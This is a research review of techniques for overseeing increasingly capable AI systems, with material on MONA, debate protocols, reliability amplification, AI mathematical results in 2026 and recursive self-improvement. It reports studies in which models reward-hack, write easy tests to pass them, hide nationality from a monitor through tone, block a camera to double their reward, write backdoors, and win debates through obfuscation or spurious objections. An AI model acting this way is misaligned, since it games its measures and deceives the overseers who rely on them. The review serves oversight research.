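The other figures aren't forecasts either, because Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains of steps, assuming that trends continue in straight lines and that failures at different steps are unrelated. They also had to tell the models to misbehave. In Backdoor Code, the stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot. The study's method is more useful than its figures, because researchers can use it to test whether a given form of oversight gets easier or harder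 as overseers and the models they oversee both improve.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to one link of such a chain in actual training. A small Gemini model judged a stronger model's answers to competition-style mathematics problems, and its verdicts were the stronger model's reward. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The stronger model started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge. As training continued, the stronger model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The researchers never updated the judge, so it fell behind within a single training run.

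### Approving steps before anyone sees the outcome

An overseer that can't recognise a clever trick may still be able to avoid teaching it. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens any series of actions that ends in a high reward, including early actions that helped only by corrupting a later measurement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive by training each step separately. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and at each step the system maximises:

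reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

Ordinary reinforcement learning would also count the rewards of all later steps. In MONA, the overseer's approval is a forecast of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what the step leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, such as tests that all had the same correct output, and then wrote a trivial program that passed. With MONA, the model received less reward, but its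 programs did better on thorough tests that it never saw.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide on the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model didn't mention it but conveyed it through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's as a cause for concern. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

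The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which a program is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. With ordinary training, the program learned to block the camera with one box and then collect the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in only one box.

All three tricks are forms of causal Goodhart, because the system acts on the measurement instead of the task. MONA prevents them only when they take more than one step. The system can still cheat in a single step by writing a program that lists the expected answers to known tests, or by flattering the user. It also still has an incentive to make each step look good to the overseer.

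The main drawback is that the system can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. No human overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. The drawback is serious for a bootstrapping loop, which is supposed to go beyond its overseer. Amplifying the overseer would let the system learn more strategies, but only those whose value the better overseer can foresee.

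Using actual outcomes to improve the forecasts can bring the hacking back. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used the result as the approval, the model being trained learned to signal nationality to the copy through its tone. They warn that a prediction market could fail the same way, because traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high reward without anyone learning why.

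Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the published results for the camera task. An ordinarily trained network cheated 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned approximation, as any practical use would require. In the best run, the network never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath's run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. A network that rarely achieves anything will also rarely cheat, so it is still unknown whether learned approval stays safe once the network becomes competent.

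### Letting systems argue before a weaker judge

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed supervising AI systems through debate. The debaters compete to convince a judge who is weaker than either of them, rather than exchanging arguments to find an answer together. Debate is mainly meant to counter adversarial Goodhart. A system trying to win can benefit from misleading the judge, so debate rewards an equally capable opponent for exposing the deception.

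*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model submits a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The opponent disputes a step that relies on an outside library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the system runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

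The early theory assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) makes the same assumption and predicts that the number of queries needed to judge a debate grows only logarithmically. It leaves open whether debates between real models behave this way.

With limited debaters, a dishonest one can exploit the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran debates between people, many of them about physics, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. They illustrate this with a 617-digit number that is known to have prime factors, although nobody has found them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and argues as follows:

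1. The number has no prime factor below X.
2. The number has no prime factor above X.

At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which. If the debate moves on to smaller ranges, almost none of them contains a factor, so spot checks nearly always favour the dishonest side.

A judge might see through this example because factoring is known to be hard, but the physics arguments contained no such clue. To build such an argument, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats the process. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge can't distrust all arguments of this kind. Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

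The honest side also can't always write out its whole argument. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, reasoning that is short for a model can become impossibly long when broken into steps that a person can judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution changes the opponent's task. A "prover" splits its claim into subclaims, and the opponent, an "estimator", gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, a person judges one small claim. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimate was, but only if it correctly said whether the estimate was too high or too low.

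Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the error again in the next round, the estimate is off by about one point. The prover gains very little from an error it can't locate.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only under two assumptions. The first is *provability*, which means that the prover can correctly answer every subquestion its argument raises. The second is *stability*, which means that if each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small ρ.

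Suppose two thirds of studies support a drug, and the claim is that most do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to make the claim false, so ρ is 4. If all 100 steps of an argument must be right, ρ is 100, because a single error that is equally likely to be in any step gives each step a 1% chance of being wrong but always ruins the conclusion. The protocol may therefore reject a correct argument that depends on every detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety. Even without stability, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover.

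Their proof lets the estimator use more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2³ᑫ for q subclaims. With ten subclaims, that term alone is about a billion, so each claim can be split into only a few subclaims at a time. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability.

Li and colleagues' newer protocol handles the same class of problems with random checks. The opponent must either show that the prover's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses, or pick a subclaim at random to pursue. Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when at most 49 do. At least 17 of the 66 must then be misreported, so a random pick from the 66 finds one at least a quarter of the time. If the prover had said 50 of 99, a single misreported paper could remove the majority, and the opponent could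 object that the argument is too sensitive.

With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 300 debates expose it with 99% probability. Checking every claim at the lowest level would take almost a million checks. The protocol also makes honesty the best strategy on each question, whatever the opponent does, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee holds only on average. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on these problems unless it uses information about how people judge, beyond the answers they give.

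Both protocols assume that the final human judgement is right. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds that learning through debate is brittle when the judge's feedback is noisy, and that setting debaters against each other can work less well than having them cooperate.

Real judges are noisy, and Kenton and colleagues trained models against one, adding a critic that argued against each solution and received more reward when the solver received less. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for training on correct answers. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak as training continued, so a developer would have less need to know when to stop.

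But debate also adds a second model, the critic, that tries to win over the judge. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but also ruled out more careful explanations. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrain them. They cite a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

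Human judges may gain more from debate than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technical topics. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though they still chose wrongly about four times in ten. Talking to a single adviser who argued for one answer didn't help. Among model judges that were given no such beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the decline could be due to chance. A fast training loop would have to rely mostly on model judges, for which the benefit is less dependable.

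### Stopping rare errors from multiplying

When agents divide a task, one agent's mistake can ruin the result, and repeated amplification makes this worse. If a decision combines ten answers, each with a 1% chance of a ruinous failure, the decision fails almost 10% of the time. If the next model has that same failure rate and another round combines ten of its answers, the result fails about 63% of the time.

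In 2016 Christiano proposed *reliability amplification* to counter this. Instead of using one copy's answer, the procedure draws three copies, lets them talk, and has each propose an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy fails with probability ε, and two sound copies can always outvote a bad one, the group fails only when at least two copies do:

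probability of failure = 3ε² − 2ε³

The vote lowers a failure rate of 1% to 0.03%. Combining ten such answers raises it to 0.3%, still below the starting rate, and a second round of voting and combining lowers it to about 0.03%. But if each copy fails 5% of the time, the vote lowers the rate to 0.7% and combining ten answers raises it to 7%. In this example, errors shrink from round to round only if the starting rate is below about 3.5% and distillation adds no failures of its own.

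Computer engineers have long used majority votes to correct faults, but they can usually assume that sound machines give identical results. Sound copies of an AI may instead propose different good plans. If there are 99 good plans and one bad one, and the copies can't recognise one another's good plans, voting leaves the failure rate at 1%. Plans with several steps are harder still, because once the group adopts one copy's first step, the others may not know how to continue. The copies therefore need a shared plan that any of them could carry out.

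The method also assumes that copies fail at random, since a vote does worse than a single copy on questions that most copies get wrong. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem, which he called *security amplification*. A bad copy must also be no cleverer than the others, or it could persuade them. Reliability amplification therefore protects against a mild form of adversarial Goodhart, in which an occasional bad copy promotes its own proposal, but not against errors that all the copies share.

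Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven judges, though they did not test Christiano's scheme. Among people, a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among models, no method of voting or discussion significantly improved the group's accuracy, even with more judges. In panels of similar models, judges in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than judges in a mistaken minority adopted the right one. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. Letting three copies of the same model talk before they vote could therefore spread the error that the vote is supposed to remove. Using three different models might avoid this, but it would be harder to ensure that none of them is much cleverer than the rest.

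## From checkable problems to general intelligence

AlphaGo Zero improved greatly with a reliable outside check. Whether bootstrapping can lead to general intelligence depends largely on how much of the ability gained on checkable tasks transfers to tasks without such a check.

### What AI solved in 2026

The most impressive results come from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* answered that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In the solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite.

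On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof.

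The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent, roughly the length of a hundred novels. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

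Other famous problems were solved that autumn. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported, a startup called Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, came the same month.

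Models also improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

### Which part of the process gets the credit

The Navier–Stokes attempt combined nearly everything that might have helped. OpenAI had been training the underlying model only since 28 August and described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. During the run, it replaced the model with a version trained for longer. Thousands of copies thought at length, exchanged messages and built on the Euler proof.

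OpenAI's mathematicians also directed the agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Staff decided which problem looked most promising and used a coding tool to collect each group's best insights and pass them to the others. The successful group received this kind of guidance.

Separating these causes would take several more runs, such as giving a single agent the same 130 billion tokens, forbidding the 10,000 agents to communicate, withholding the Euler proof, or using an older model in the same arrangement. OpenAI reported no such comparisons. The Euler result needed about a hundredth as many agents, which suggests that the new model was a large part of the improvement, but OpenAI had also expected the Euler problem to be easier.

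OpenAI also didn't show that the run completed a full bootstrapping loop. The agents' prompts included the Euler proof, so later work started from earlier work, but OpenAI didn't say whether the further-trained model had learned from anything the agents produced. The run is strong evidence for amplification, but it provides little evidence about whether distilling the results would produce a better starting point for the next round.

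The agents also had earlier work to start from. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a possible way to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up their approach with the help of language models, and by 15 August had proved a blow-up in the Euler equations. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Credit is still in dispute. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

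People had also supplied the problem. The Clay Institute had published an exact statement of what would count as a solution, and mathematicians had long agreed that a solution was worth finding. A proof checker could therefore do most of the evaluation, and nobody had to answer Gwern's question of how to tell a valuable theorem from a trivial one.

On ARC-AGI-3, the models in November were different from those in March, and their developers may have trained them on similar environments. The same model, however, scored 30 points higher with the adapted setup than with the other, so the setup around a model can evidently matter a great deal. But the environments all have clear conditions for success, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how well a model handles tasks without them.

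### Does training on one subject help with another?

Rahman and colleagues, whose majority-vote experiments often ended in collapse, also measured transfer between subjects when training used correct answers. They trained small models on just eight mathematics or science problems, repeated until the reward stopped rising, then tested them on both subjects. The gains, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Mathematics, after training on mathematics | Mathematics, after training on science | Science, after training on science | Science, after training on mathematics |
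|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.7 | 25.3 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.1 | 32.3 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.8 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

Training on eight science problems improved the general Qwen model's mathematics as much as training on eight mathematics problems did. Eight science problems can't have taught the model much mathematics, so this transfer probably came from the model getting better at using what it already knew. In another test, training on puzzles about graphs (networks of points and links) raised mathematics scores by 21 points for a larger Qwen model and 9 points for a larger Llama model.

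Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two families to pre-training. If that is right, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks should carry over well to subjects in which pre-training has left a lot of unused ability, and poorly elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show whether judgement about research is one of those subjects, because all its tests had answer keys.

### Judgement, writing and research planning

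A clean experiment would take two copies of a model, train only one on mathematics and code, and have people compare the essays or research plans the two copies write. Most of the available evidence is less direct. It comes from testing finished models on work that requires judgement, after they have had a great deal of training on checkable tasks. A poor result shows that the training wasn't enough, but the training may still have helped.

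METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included such work in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new evaluations for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The second result matters for bootstrapping because a loop meant to improve philosophical reasoning would need a judge that can score such arguments well.

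In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the reviewers scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

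The agents' early ideas were close to the human authors'. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They finished with more than half of the money unspent.

When the agents' work went through self-review, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision, and they raised many of the problems that the human reviewers found later. The agents responded by adding caveats. The judge was reasonably good, so a better grader would not have fixed the problem. Reflection failed because the agents couldn't, or at least didn't, use justified criticism to produce a better study.

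Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own methods. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures. Both models are older than the ones that set the records in November.

The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes earlier studies in which people rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out the ideas, the advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher. The novelty ratings were a proxy for project quality, and selecting for them would have favoured the wrong ideas. The review also reports that teams of agents did worse than their best member and that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. Many of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025.

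Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a good next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a next step is a much smaller decision than choosing what to study, since a person has already set the direction. But research consists largely of such decisions, and the improvement took only five months.

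### How much of AI research AI already does

AI research is the most important test of transfer, because an AI system that did it well could improve its successors at everything else. Some of the work is checkable, such as reproducing a published result, but deciding which result to pursue mostly isn't. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that AI systems' success rate on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results from the original code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later.

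In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of this work AI does. The company estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude then graded the AI's part using the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy).

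At AL4, the AI leads a task, which means it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude did not reach AL5 on any task. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI.

One copy of Claude gathered evidence about Claude's work and another graded it, and the two could easily share a bias. A constant bias wouldn't by itself produce a rise from under 1% to 26%. But if much of the work was close to the line between collaborating and leading, a slightly lenient grader could raise the percentage a lot. Having people grade a random sample of the tasks would help settle this.

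Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected less to the number than to what people inferred from it. Narayanan argued that delegating a task isn't the same as automating it, that automating tasks isn't the same as automating the whole process, and that none of these guarantees faster progress. The precedent Narayanan cites is software, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving them the work in between that is hard to formalise.

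Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes an outside assessment of Anthropic. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The assessors found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and they saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

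Outsiders can't check much of this. The assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubling also refers to an index that combines benchmark scores, so it can show that models are improving faster on benchmarks but is much weaker evidence about their judgement.

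Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. That acceleration depends on a loop with three links: better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. The first link looks much stronger than Davidson had thought. The second could still weaken if researchers run short of computing power for experiments, or if the best new methods only work in larger training runs. A doubling of speed rules out the view that such limits would slow progress immediately, but they could still slow it later.

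### The case for take-off

In his Forethought essay describing AlphaGo Zero's loop, Toby Ord argued that amplification and distillation of language models could credibly improve general intelligence itself. Earlier self-improving systems either worked in a narrow field or improved only some abilities and got stuck on the others. A language model starts with some competence at nearly everything, so a better one might be better at every part of the work. He also thought each round might take much less time than the gap between major pre-training runs.

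OpenAI replaced its model within a few days of starting the Navier–Stokes effort, which fits that expectation of speed, although the company didn't describe the training. Like Gwern, Ord thought companies might keep their strongest models to themselves, and pointed out that the European Union's AI Act requires oversight only when a company deploys a model. Ord's warning about secrecy has held up, since the Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased model and the best evidence about research at Anthropic is redacted. No one has publicly tested the central claim, that repeated rounds would improve general ability and not only mathematics and code.

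Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues give a more specific scenario in *AI 2027*, published in 2025. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, cites their expectation that full automation of coding would lead within a year to systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task". Events so far are ahead of the scenario on some measures and far behind it on others. Mowshowitz estimates that the acceleration of research is several months ahead of schedule.

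Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks instead at *task horizons*. A model's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. At 80% success, *AI 2027* projected horizons 111 times as long as OpenAI's actual horizon and 114 times as long as Google's. Estimates based on the same models' benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times too long.

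Comparing the two sets of ratios suggests that the scenario was ahead of the benchmarks by a factor of about three, which is a delay of only six or seven months because METR's horizons have been doubling every four months. The gap between benchmark tasks and real work at the same companies is much larger, a factor of 33 to 41. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of about 2.3 either way, while the doubling time hardly changed. Errors of that size are too small to close the gap between benchmark tasks and real work.

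Real work is messier than a benchmark, and Naam's comparison doesn't separate the part of the gap due to missing judgement from the part due to, say, undocumented code or unclear instructions. But it gives a rough idea of how much ability can fail to carry over even between closely related tasks. At the benchmark rate of growth, closing a 33-fold gap would take about 20 months, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that from June to October.

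### The growing chasm, and the need for practice

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. But they think most attempts to measure progress towards it rely on tasks where success is easy to verify. They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, which would limit its effects on society even if models became much more capable.

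METR's results and the rejected papers support the existence of a large gap between models' abilities in mathematics and in open-ended work. It is harder to establish that the gap is growing, because showing a trend takes at least two measurements of open-ended work made with the same method. Anthropic's figures show models getting better at choosing the next step, but the gap could still be widening if their mathematics is improving faster. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models, which should help.

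Tom Reed argues that the chasm exists because models become good at what they can practise, and companies have little of the data needed to practise most things. The web contains a lot of finished code, but for most jobs it has only descriptions and advice, not records of people doing the work. Reed's example is the card game Dominion, where a model can write persuasive strategy advice and still play badly. More efficient learning wouldn't help where the relevant data doesn't exist.

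Simulation wouldn't necessarily help either, since a model can't tell whether it is improving at a task it doesn't yet understand. Some facts, such as what customers will want from a new product, don't exist until people choose. No amount of thinking can supply them, just as none can recover Christiano's patternless table. Reed thinks a sealed data centre that improved its models against its own tests would reach only a "Goodhart Singularity", in which scores rise sharply but ability outside the laboratory doesn't. Reed cites SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, where the programs' maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept.

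According to Reed, the alternative is slow and expensive deployment in the real economy. Yang and colleagues make a related technical point. They describe five levels of decreasing human supervision in training, from people judging every answer to a loop in which the model, its tasks and its rewards all develop together. They call the last level an idealisation, and even there people still help set goals and carry out independent audits.

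The transfer experiments count somewhat against Reed's argument, because practice on science problems improved mathematics. The ARC-AGI-3 results do too, if developers didn't train on anything very similar. The Navier–Stokes proof is weaker evidence against it, because although nobody could practise that problem, models have practised enormous numbers of proofs. However, "practice" can be defined broadly enough after the fact to explain almost any success. A clearer test would be a field where companies have few records of what worked, such as negotiation. If models trained mainly on mathematics and code became excellent negotiators, as confirmed by the outcomes of real negotiations, that would seriously undermine Reed's argument.

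Reed may also expect too much of deployment. Reed treats customers, voters and profits as the ultimate measures, but a model trained on customers' reactions is still optimising a proxy. It could learn to satisfy people without helping them, a problem that Christiano and colleagues raised about user satisfaction. Deployment would supply facts that a sealed loop can't generate, but somebody would still have to work out which reactions reflect good work.
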